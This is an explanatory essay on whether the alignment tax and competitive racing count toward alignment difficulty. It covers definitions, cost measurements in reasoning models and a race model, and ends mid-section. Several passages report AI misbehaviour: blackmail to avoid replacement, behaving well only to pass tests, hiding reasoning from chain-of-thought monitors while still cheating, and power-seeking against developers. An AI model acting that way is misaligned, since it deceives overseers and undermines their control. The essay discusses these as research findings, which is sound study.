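# Whether the Alignment Tax and Competitive Pressure Count as Part of Alignment Difficulty

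## What is in dispute when people call alignment easy or hard

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to try to do what its developers or users intend. Researchers disagree about how difficult this will be for systems more capable than people. Some think present methods will be nearly enough, and others doubt any method ever will be. They disagree partly about the machines and how developers train them, and partly about what "difficulty" means. Some people use the word only for the difficulty of finding a working method, while others also count the money, time or performance that developers give up to use the method, and whether every developer who needs it will use it.

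A hypothetical case shows how these usages differ. Researchers have found a method that reliably aligns powerful AI. Any developer can use it, but it delays a new system by nine months. Six developers are racing to build such a system, and four accept the delay. The other two skip the method because they fear losing the race. They release systems they cannot control, and a catastrophe follows. One could say that alignment was not hard in this world, since the method existed and four developers used it, or that it was hard, since the six together failed to solve the problem even with so much at stake.

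The case is fictional, but people who plan for advanced AI take such situations seriously. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes one plan in which a company is two to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses that lead for safety work. The delay in the nine-month case would use up even the longest such lead. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes draft plans for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, also includes the step that the catastrophe depends on, which is that competitors who are racing hard will decline to use the leader's solution if aligning a system stays expensive.

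### What an aligned system is, and what an unaligned one might do

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, calls an AI system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He gives the example of a human assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the employer likes them. The assistant is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to do what the employer wanted. The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill, so an aligned system can still misread an instruction or overlook a side effect. Christiano grants that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because broader ones include problems that seem to him less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He also calls his wording extremely imprecise, since nobody has settled what "trying" or "what the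 operator wants" should mean for a machine.

Wrong motives are a serious worry mainly in systems that outperform the best humans at work such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how to gain and keep power over people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that such a system would often have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. If its goal differs from what the developers intended, the system may seek power over them. Carlsmith contrasts this with the passive damage of a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, since a capable system with a conflicting goal could work against every attempt to stop it. In the worst outcome, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent in 2021, and raised the figure to more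 than 10 percent a year later.

Carlsmith uses a story about chimpanzees to explain why anyone would release a system like that. Scientists engineer chimpanzees that are much smarter than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they design vaccines and business strategies in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't want to help people and would take power if it got them more food. Even so, the pressure to use them would grow with every pandemic or election they could help with, and anyone who refused would fall behind those who used them. On this view, the dangerous systems are the useful ones, because few people would buy a system that openly misbehaves.

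### Why nobody knows how hard it is

Some difficulty is to be expected because safety is an additional property and takes additional effort. Carlsmith makes the comparison that a plane that flies safely in many conditions is harder to build than a plane that flies at all, but this doesn't show how much effort AI will need. Ordinary tests don't settle the matter either, because a system that would get closer to its goal by passing a safety test has a reason to behave well during the test. Good results may therefore come from a well-aligned system or from one that behaves well only to pass. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

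Experience with recent models has not settled how hard alignment is. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026), who leads alignment research at Anthropic, reports that simple additions to the training data reduced one class of misbehaviour in the company's models, including blackmail to avoid replacement, to essentially zero on its tests. In January 2026 he was more optimistic than ever before, yet he described the work as alignment "on easy mode" because researchers could still read and understand what the models produced. His colleague Evan Hubinger (2025) makes much the same observation in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but is more pessimistic. The misaligned models that researchers had caught by then were easy to catch because they wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words. Hubinger expects later systems to hide it better, and thinks the evidence so far does little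 to rule out that alignment is very hard.

### Olah's range of projects

The usual picture of this uncertainty comes from a 2023 Twitter thread by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic. Olah drew difficulty as a line running from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". The steam engine stands for a problem that engineers can solve by patient tinkering, and Apollo for one that takes an enormous, well-funded effort. P versus NP is the question in theoretical computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. By 2023, mathematicians had worked on it for half a century without settling it.

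An easy world is one in which alignment is about as difficult as building the steam engine, and a hard world is one in which it is about as difficult as solving P versus NP, or more so. Hubinger describes the steam-engine world as one where developers need only train away faults that they can readily detect. In Anthropic's similar optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly. In its pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than humans, so nobody should build one. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* later divided the scale more finely, according to which techniques would be sufficient.

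The line seems to measure a single quantity, but it is hard to say which. One candidate is person-years of work, which *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) uses, with rough estimates that its author obtained from AI models.

| Project | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, total needed for a solution | 6,000–60,000 |
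| AI safety and alignment, 2001 to 2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

These figures are uncertain, but their order is still informative. The P versus NP total is an admitted guess, and the AI models gave conflicting answers about how much alignment work people had already done. Measured by effort alone, P versus NP belongs next to the steam engine, and Apollo is at least fifty times harder than either. Olah's order makes sense only if the upper part of the line measures something other than effort. The post suggests that it measures how far a problem needs a new idea that money and staff alone cannot produce.

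The steam engine estimate also bears on the nine-month case, because at least two thirds of its person-years belong to boiler inspectors, who made sure that owners kept their boilers safe. The inventors, physicists and engineers who worked out how to make a boiler safe account for perhaps 2,600 to 9,500 person-years. Counting enforcement as part of the work therefore makes this standard example of an easy problem three to five times larger.

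### Three meanings of difficulty

The alignment tax is the extra resources or lost performance involved in making a system aligned rather than unaligned. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, it can include developers' time and computing power as well as money. In the nine-month case, the tax is the delay. Competitive pressure is the incentive to avoid the tax because a rival who avoids it would gain ground. This pressure led the two developers to go ahead without the method.

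On the technical definition, difficulty is how hard it is to find and apply a method that works, regardless of who uses it. On the sociotechnical definition, difficulty includes everything that could prevent actual developers from reaching a safe outcome, including the alignment tax, competitive pressure and problems with adoption. On the comparative definition, which derives from a premise in Carlsmith's argument, difficulty is how much harder it is to build a safe system than an unsafe one that people would be tempted to deploy.

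The three definitions lead to different conclusions about the same catastrophe. Under the technical definition, alignment was not hard by the time the race was under way, although the case doesn't specify how many years the discovery took. Under the sociotechnical definition, it was hard, because two of the six developers were enough to cause the disaster. Under the comparative definition, the answer depends on whether the nine months make a safe system *much* harder to build, as Carlsmith's premise requires. That is a matter of judgement, and the race may affect it by making each extra month a greater disadvantage and unsafe systems more tempting.

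### What hangs on the choice

A probability that alignment is easy means little unless one knows which definition of "easy" it uses. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that researchers will find a workable method with moderate effort and, if they do, a 50 percent chance that every developer who needs it will use it. On the technical definition, the forecaster should put the chance that alignment is easy at 80 percent. If the definition also requires adoption, the chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. Two people who gave these different figures would seem to disagree about AI, even though their beliefs could be identical.

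Estimates of the chance of catastrophe can be misread in a similar way. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent in January 2026. It also reports Greenblatt's view that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7 percent. The two figures are close, but Greenblatt's depends on a great effort that the world has yet to make, while Dalrymple's assumes no further progress on alignment. Neither figure measures how hard alignment is in the technical sense.

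People can also count the same danger twice. Carlsmith's argument gives separate probabilities for a premise about how hard aligned systems are to build and a later one about whether people will deploy misaligned systems that go on to seek power on a damaging scale. Someone who raises both probabilities because of the race will end up with too high a total. Estimating only the first and reporting it as the risk from AI leaves out what happened in the nine-month case.

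The choice of definition also affects which work looks worth doing. In 2023 Anthropic planned to focus on safe training methods if alignment proved moderately difficult. In an optimistic scenario it might turn towards helping policymakers with structural risks, and in a pessimistic one it would gather evidence for a halt. Under that plan, "easy" is a reason to shift attention from technical research to institutions, which is sensible if the word is meant in the technical sense. A government that understood it in the sociotechnical sense would conclude that institutions were already in good order. "Hard" can mislead just as badly. Suppose a funder hears that alignment was hard in the nine-month world and pays for a second method with the same nine-month delay. That method would not have changed the outcome, whereas one with a shorter delay, or a rule that bound all six developers, might have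 helped.

A recent exchange shows how people mix these meanings. Hubinger wrote of the steam-engine world, "We could still fail, even in that world", but added that he did not expect failure there. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an essay in reply, argues that failure is still likely and describes two ways it could happen. In the first, methods that worked on a weaker system break down on a much stronger one, and the developers get no second attempt. In the second, the leading developer knows how to align its system but rushes ahead anyway, because it fears a competitor or wants power. The second is close to the nine-month case, and is a reason to call alignment hard only under a sociotechnical definition. The first is a claim about the technical problem, and readers disputed whether a world where it happens should count as a steam-engine world. One reader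 took the label to mean that current training and testing techniques keep working all the way to superintelligence, which rules out the breakdown. Another took it to mean an amount of labour, in effect person-hours, without implying anything about how people spend them.

Even with an agreed definition, the argument would have continued. The essay's author puts the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10 percent even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, and considers the danger much greater if they do not. Hubinger thinks developers are "very much up to that challenge".

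## The alignment tax: what it measures and against what baseline

In the nine-month case, the alignment tax is a delay of stipulated length. For real systems, people have to decide what to count toward the tax and which unaligned system to compare the aligned one with. These choices can change the size of the tax and even its sign.

LessWrong describes the two extremes of the alignment tax. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all the system's usefulness, so a developer has to choose between an unaligned system and no system.

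Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, put the same limits at 0 percent and infinity in 2021. He counts the tax as infinite if an unsafe AI could devise and carry out plans that a safe one could not, however much extra time, money or computing power the safe one had. Byrnes would not reject a method for that reason alone, because the safe system might still be able to do safety research beyond human ability, and that research could lead to a better method.

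The three definitions of difficulty hardly differ when the alignment tax is at its maximum, because a method that leaves nothing useful is a poor solution under any of them. They can still differ when the tax is zero, since the method may have taken decades to find.

### Yudkowsky's proposition and Christiano's term

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, stated the idea as a claim about time. In February 2017 Yudkowsky published a proposition for readers to vote on, which compares two projects:

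- Project Path 1 produces an aligned advanced AI. The project is responsible and hurries where it can, but it takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25 percent.
- Project Path 2 produces an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on its abilities. The project cuts every possible corner.

Both projects have access to the same ideas for making AI more capable and to similar computing resources. The proposition is that Path 1 will ordinarily take at least 50 percent or two years longer than Path 2, whichever is less. This extra time is serial, meaning that it consists of steps that must follow one another, so adding staff cannot simply remove it.

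If Path 2 takes T years, Path 1 must take at least T + min(0.5T, 2) years for the proposition to be true. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one must take at least three, and if the reckless project takes ten, the careful one must take at least twelve. The nine-month delay would be long enough only if the reckless project took eighteen months or less.

Yudkowsky's threshold gives one possible meaning to "much harder" in the comparative definition, but it depends on the other terms of the proposition. The proposition allows the careful project to fail almost three times in four, and a government that wanted a 95 percent chance of success would presumably need to allow more time. The projects also build different things, since only Path 2 has to end in an unlimited superintelligence. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure what it takes to align a single system.

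Yudkowsky argues partly from other kinds of engineering. Engineers take extraordinary care when checking a space probe that they cannot correct after launch, and NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line. A careful AI project would similarly have to build monitoring tools, keep some components small enough for people to inspect, and have humans review the system's major actions, which would hold the system to human speed. It would also stop to investigate surprising behaviour, whereas a reckless project would try patches until the system ran again. These comparisons make some delay plausible, but they are weak evidence for a 50 percent figure, because Yudkowsky chose fields with severe safety demands and mostly offers impressions of how burdensome those demands are.

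Yudkowsky adds that alignment could be "easy in theory" and still take 50 percent more development time in practice. A project manager would expect this of any feature that affects every part of a program and has to work the first time. The technical definition covers applying a method as well as finding one, so engineers' extra labour is part of both the tax and technical difficulty. Only the willingness to do that extra work falls wholly outside the technical definition.

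Wiktionary's earliest recorded use of "alignment tax" is from a talk Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and called the tax the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He also distinguished reducing the tax from getting people to pay it. The talk's overview slide, which he posted in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), divides the problem of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that the slide applies the tax only to alignment. On that division, the tax excludes the cost of preventing a well-meaning system's honest mistakes, which Christiano's definition does not count as alignment failures.

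### Performance, money and time

Around the start of 2023, Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned well enough to release.

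Leike proposes measuring the performance tax as the percentage of extra computing power that an aligned model needs, when answering, to match the unaligned model. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100 percent. In another example, a model needs four answers on 10 percent of its tasks, and Leike puts the tax at 40 percent. A reader noticed that it should be 30 percent, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 comes to 1.3 times the original computing power. If no amount of extra computing power restores the lost ability, the tax by this measure is infinite, as in Byrnes's upper limit.

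InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, illustrates the other two taxes. Leike guesses that developing it cost roughly 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment process took about nine months, but OpenAI could later produce a good model within three because it could reuse much of the data and code. Leike warns against extrapolating this trend because the same techniques will eventually stop working on more capable models. People will struggle to judge those models' work on hard tasks, so developers will need evaluation methods that use help from other AI systems.

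Leike also considers counting the whole field's research as a development tax on future AI. If somebody found a method that worked at every level of capability, this tax would arise only once. On this broad reading, the tax includes the search for a method, which is central to the technical definition, so adding the tax to technical difficulty would count the search twice.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had already made a similar division for competing systems. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals or better, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if its developers can create it as soon or nearly as soon. Leike's performance tax makes a system less performance-competitive, his development tax makes it less cost-competitive, and his time-to-deployment tax makes it less date-competitive.

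The match is imperfect because Kokotajlo includes running costs under cost, so a developer who makes up for lost performance by having the model write several answers turns a performance problem into a cost problem. Kokotajlo also compares a system with its rivals, while Leike compares it with an unaligned version of itself. A developer with a long lead can therefore have the most competitive system despite a heavy alignment tax, and one with no tax can still lose to someone with a better model.

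Which part of the alignment tax matters depends on how AI projects compete. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, an AI system improves so quickly that the first project to build it gains control of the future. A project that takes 100 days longer loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In another scenario, AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades. Even a nine-month delay would hardly matter there, and which designs spread would depend on price and performance.

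Leike similarly thinks the tolerable tax depends on how a system is used. Even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily move to a competitor. AI systems that do alignment research don't compete for customers, so a much higher tax could be acceptable. If the computing for such research cost 1 percent as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000 percent tax would raise it to 11 percent of that development cost, which a developer might well accept.

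### Which unaligned system to compare with

Researchers who measure a performance tax have used several baselines. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the pretrained model and defines the tax as

Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

where Φ is a score on general tests and the two θs are the model's parameters before and after safety alignment, which may take several stages of training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) is about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Its baseline is the reasoning model just before safety training, and its tax is any drop in reasoning performance from there. If performance stays level or rises the tax is zero, so a negative tax cannot occur under this definition.

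*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares the alignment tax across languages. The researchers made their baselines by disabling refusals in copies of four finished open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They altered each copy's parameters so that it could no longer represent one internal pattern associated with refusing. The copies kept most of their other abilities.

Using a pretrained model as the baseline makes the alignment tax look small, because pretrained models continue a text instead of following instructions, which makes them awkward to use. Leike reports that people on average preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the pretrained GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given examples to follow. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests can therefore look like a pure gain, although the refusals make the model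 less useful. Comparing a finished model with a copy whose refusals are disabled gives a better estimate of that loss, but both versions still have the rest of the alignment training, so the comparison doesn't measure its effect.

The right baseline for measuring competitive pressure is the most useful system that a reckless rival could build with the same knowledge. None of these baselines quite matches it. Such a rival would keep every part of alignment training that customers like and drop the parts that cost more than they earn, so it would not release a raw pretrained model.

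### Whether the tax can be negative

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post from September 2024, proposes that alignment can make a system more capable, which would make the tax negative. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The leading companies adopted RLHF because it made their products better, and GPT-4 is both more useful and better behaved than the pretrained model it came from. Another example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did about four times better on a hard test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The post attributes this improvement to rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, although a commenter noted that OpenAI's public documentation neither confirmed nor denied that o1 was trained this way.

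These examples are meant as modest precedents for a technique that nobody has yet found, one that would make AI much safer and also so much more capable that even a developer with no interest in safety would have to use it. If the method in the nine-month case had been such a technique, the two developers who skipped it would have had no reason to.

Commenters objected that RLHF teaches helpfulness and harmlessness together. One doubted that a model whose raters rewarded only helpful answers would lose any ability, and thought it would probably gain some. A model that also learns to refuse still has an alignment tax compared with that model. Another pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while the nearest safe transformative AI remained harder to build than the nearest dangerous one. The GPT-4 example concerns average usefulness, while the comparative definition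 concerns the gap between those two systems.

Another objection was that an agent with a single clear goal will pursue it less well if it must also serve someone else's. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, replied that developers should build the agent so that its own goals include other people's. Nobody has built such a system, but Rosenblatt suspects that many social skills depend on this design, in which case it would also make the agent more capable.

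Byrnes had argued three years earlier that some trade-off is inevitable. He pictures a dial with a safer, less capable AI at one end and a more capable, less safe one at the other. An AI works faster if it doesn't have to wait for people to understand and approve its plans. It can do more with unrestricted internet access, money and extra computers, but it can also do more damage. Some testing helps developers improve their product, but beyond a certain amount it takes staff and computing power away from building the next one.

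Whether the alignment tax is positive or negative can depend on the baseline. Suppose an old training method scores 80 on performance with few precautions and 70 with many, while a new method scores 95 and 90. A developer who moves from the old method with few precautions to the new one with many gains 10 points, so the tax appears negative. But the developer could gain another 5 points by relaxing the precautions, and so could any rival. *The case for a negative alignment tax* allows for such choices even after a technique has improved the whole range of options. Competitive pressure depends on those 5 points, which are still available after the gain of 10.

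### What the measurements have found

Early results suggested that the tax would shrink as models grew. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that larger models did not incur significant alignment taxes. OpenAI found in 2022 that InstructGPT's training lowered its scores on some tests of question answering and translation, and recovered most of the loss by mixing in pretraining data. That year Anthropic found that RLHF made its smaller models worse at many tasks, but its 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when given no examples and did as well as before when given some. All of these models were far weaker than today's, and none was a reasoning model.

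Safety training has caused large measured losses of accuracy in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model built from an ordinary instruction-following model, Qwen-32B-instruct. They trained it further, for five rounds, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One set of responses, DirectRefusal, contained a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. The researchers then measured each model's accuracy on three mathematics and science tests and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions it answered harmfully, as judged by another AI model.

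| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 |

SafeChain halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than four times as much. That left the model less accurate than it had been before it learned to reason.

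The table also shows how much the result depends on the baseline. The SafeChain model is 7 points less accurate than s1.1-32B, and this loss is the tax. It is 16 points more accurate than Qwen-32B-instruct, but that gain doesn't count as a negative tax because the SafeChain model is also almost twice as likely to answer harmfully. A developer choosing what to release would care more about the comparison with s1.1-32B, because that more accurate model already exists.

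Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, measuring accuracy only on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy by just 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The researchers suggest that the accuracy loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so the training required less change. The result was much worse for the other model, LIMO, which lost 8 points of accuracy while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. Because a model can lose accuracy without becoming safer, a figure for lost performance is hard to interpret without a figure for the safety gained.

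Almost all of the alignment tax here was what Leike calls a performance tax. Training on eight high-end GPUs took about ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain. Gathering the data took more effort, but a competitor deciding whether to skip the training would mainly consider the lost accuracy.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable from evidence about only one simple procedure, in which safety training comes last and nothing preserves the model's reasoning. SafeChain had earlier reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests. Refusing harmful questions is also a small part of trying to do what developers intend, and one of the questions that Huang and colleagues treat as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word.

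Later work has tried to reduce the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two approaches. One builds better sets of safety examples, and the other changes the training itself, for instance by freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods reduce the loss but leave a slight drawback. For ordinary language models, the most successful method in one comparison was model merging, which combines the parameters of several versions of a model into one.

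That survey defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which builds into the definition a claim that should be tested by experiment. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language model evaluations fail, recommends the better approach of measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

Adding safety earlier in training may lower the alignment tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic documents about AI to the text a model first learns from. This improved alignment and appeared to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper counts complexity as part of the tax, along with lost capability, because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits their existing process. Its own technique needs no new algorithm or type of model. If a method like this were sufficient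 for the systems they were building, the two holdouts in the nine-month case would gain little by skipping it.

### The cost of keeping reasoning legible

Some safety methods depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem. A person or another AI model can check this text for signs of misbehaviour, but only while it accurately reflects what the reasoning model is doing. OpenAI's researchers have used the term "monitorability tax" for two different sacrifices made to keep the text readable.

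In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), the alignment tax is an improvement that developers give up. The researchers rewarded AI agents partly according to what a monitor found in their chains of thought. A little of this training made the agents both more capable and better aligned, the kind of result that believers in a negative tax hope for. With too much, the agents hid their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. Developers may therefore have to limit this training, even though more of it would make a model look better behaved.

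OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) found that a small model that reasons at length can match the performance of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power to answer. The tax here is the extra computing power needed for the same performance, which is close to the unit Leike proposed. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make leading models meaningfully harder to monitor.

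Whether legible reasoning reduces performance seems to vary with the model and the task, at least in small models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined such models during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, monitorability rose with ability in mathematics, but in other subjects the two often moved in opposite directions. In a 4-billion-parameter model, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and together in programming. Training the smaller model to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks.

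### How the tax varies with capability and assurance

A single percentage describes one system at one level of safety. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the tax as a function instead. Let C be the total investment in making a technology more capable, and S(C, r) the investment in safety needed to keep the risk at or below r. The tax is then

T(C, r) = S(C, r) / C.

If $100 billion of capabilities work requires $10 billion of safety work, the tax is 10 percent. Cotton-Barratt counts both safety research and the cost of applying it, so this tax is a broader measure than a drop in test scores.

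For some problems, S stops growing because people can keep reusing a solution, as builders do with fire-resistant materials in ever larger buildings. In the example, the same $10 billion would be only 1 percent of a later $1 trillion. In computer security, S has to keep rising because each advance in the underlying technology opens new ways to attack it. Many problems combine the two patterns, with a large early cost and a smaller permanent one.

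The tolerated risk matters as much as the level of capability. Each value of r gives its own curve, which Cotton-Barratt calls a contour, and a lower risk requires more investment. When engineers understand a problem well, the contours tend to lie close together, because extra safety comes mostly from adding redundancy. The contours may lie far apart for AI, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. The nine-month delay is the time needed to reach one level of assurance for one generation of systems. Developers who accepted a much greater chance of failure might have needed three months, and the next generation might need three years.

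The experiments on existing models cover only a small part of this function. Huang and colleagues could count failures because a judge could read each answer and tell whether it was harmful. A developer whose system was far more capable than people, and might behave well only in order to pass, would need evidence about how it would act when it had a real chance to take power. Getting that evidence could require new ways of inspecting models, long trials under restrictions, or a decision to wait. Points lost on a mathematics test don't measure the time or resources these would take. A 7-point loss in a model with 32 billion parameters is therefore very little evidence about the tax on a superhuman system, and a loss of zero would be no better evidence.

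The tax may also vary from task to task. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using expensive, specialized agents only for tasks that carry a catastrophic risk, which are fewer than 1 percent of the total. If such an agent cost ten times as much and handled 1 percent of tasks, average costs would rise by 9 percent. If it cost 100 times as much, they would roughly double. The saving depends on recognizing the dangerous tasks in advance, which is difficult if a cheaper, less trustworthy system could do serious harm during ordinary work.

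Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the tax's peak will matter most to how hard it is for developers to coordinate. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to manage, whereas one that reaches 1,000 times the spending on capabilities would need very serious coordination. A sudden or prolonged peak would make coordination harder. In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), he guesses that the peak will come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as smart as people would find it hard to build an independent base of power, so the tax needed to prevent an existential catastrophe should be low at that stage. By the time of strong superintelligence, earlier AI systems would probably have worked out much of the theory of aligning their successors. In between, AI might speed up capabilities work much more than safety work, partly because progress in capabilities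 is easier to score.

Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in this picture, and one reader, Will Aldred, questioned whether the tax would later fall. Judging which designs are safe may take a kind of philosophical skill. Aldred put the chance that a superintelligence would have enough of it by default at 30 or 40 percent, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that the skill needed is narrower than philosophy as a whole. He described it as the ability to reason well about factual questions whose answers nobody can yet test, and said developers could select for it in small experiments where they already know the answer.

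## Competitive pressure: how a race changes the safety that developers choose

A developer deciding whether to accept the alignment tax also has to consider what its rivals will do. In the nine-month case, two developers skipped a method they could have used because they feared losing the race. A simple mathematical model shows how much such fear can reduce safety, and whether the reduction comes from the alignment tax or from the rivalry.

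### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

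Each team's payoff depends on who wins and what happens next:

- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe.
- It gets 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI is safe.
- It gets 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it.

The number e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, as each cuts its precautions a little in response to the others.

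Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. When μ is large, differences in capability tend to outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety, because skimping can add at most 1 to its score. When μ is close to 0, capability hardly matters, and in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

The result also depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

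s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if this formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to make up for their lower capability. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to races in which capability ranges from 0 to 2.

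| Chance of disaster (%) | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 0 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Each team knows its own | 33 | 67 | 19 | 44 |
| Everyone knows all of them | 42 | 67 | 23 | 45 |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer or leaves it unchanged. The race is always safest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to hurry. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's varies. For example, with two teams, a maximum capability of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's.

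Adding teams usually raises the risk, as it does throughout the table. But it can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

These findings don't justify secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could control the flow of information very far, and they point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust. The race they model is unusually decisive, because the smallest advantage guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a larger chance of winning. The percentages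 in the table may therefore be too high for a market where several companies can prosper at once.

### Adding the price of safety

In the original model, a team always gives up one unit of capability for full safety. To represent the alignment tax, let that amount be k, so that the team's score becomes c − ks. This extension is for illustration and does not come from *Racing to the Precipice*.

Suppose two teams both know that one leads by D. The leader chooses its safety level s, and the follower then decides whether to choose a lower one.

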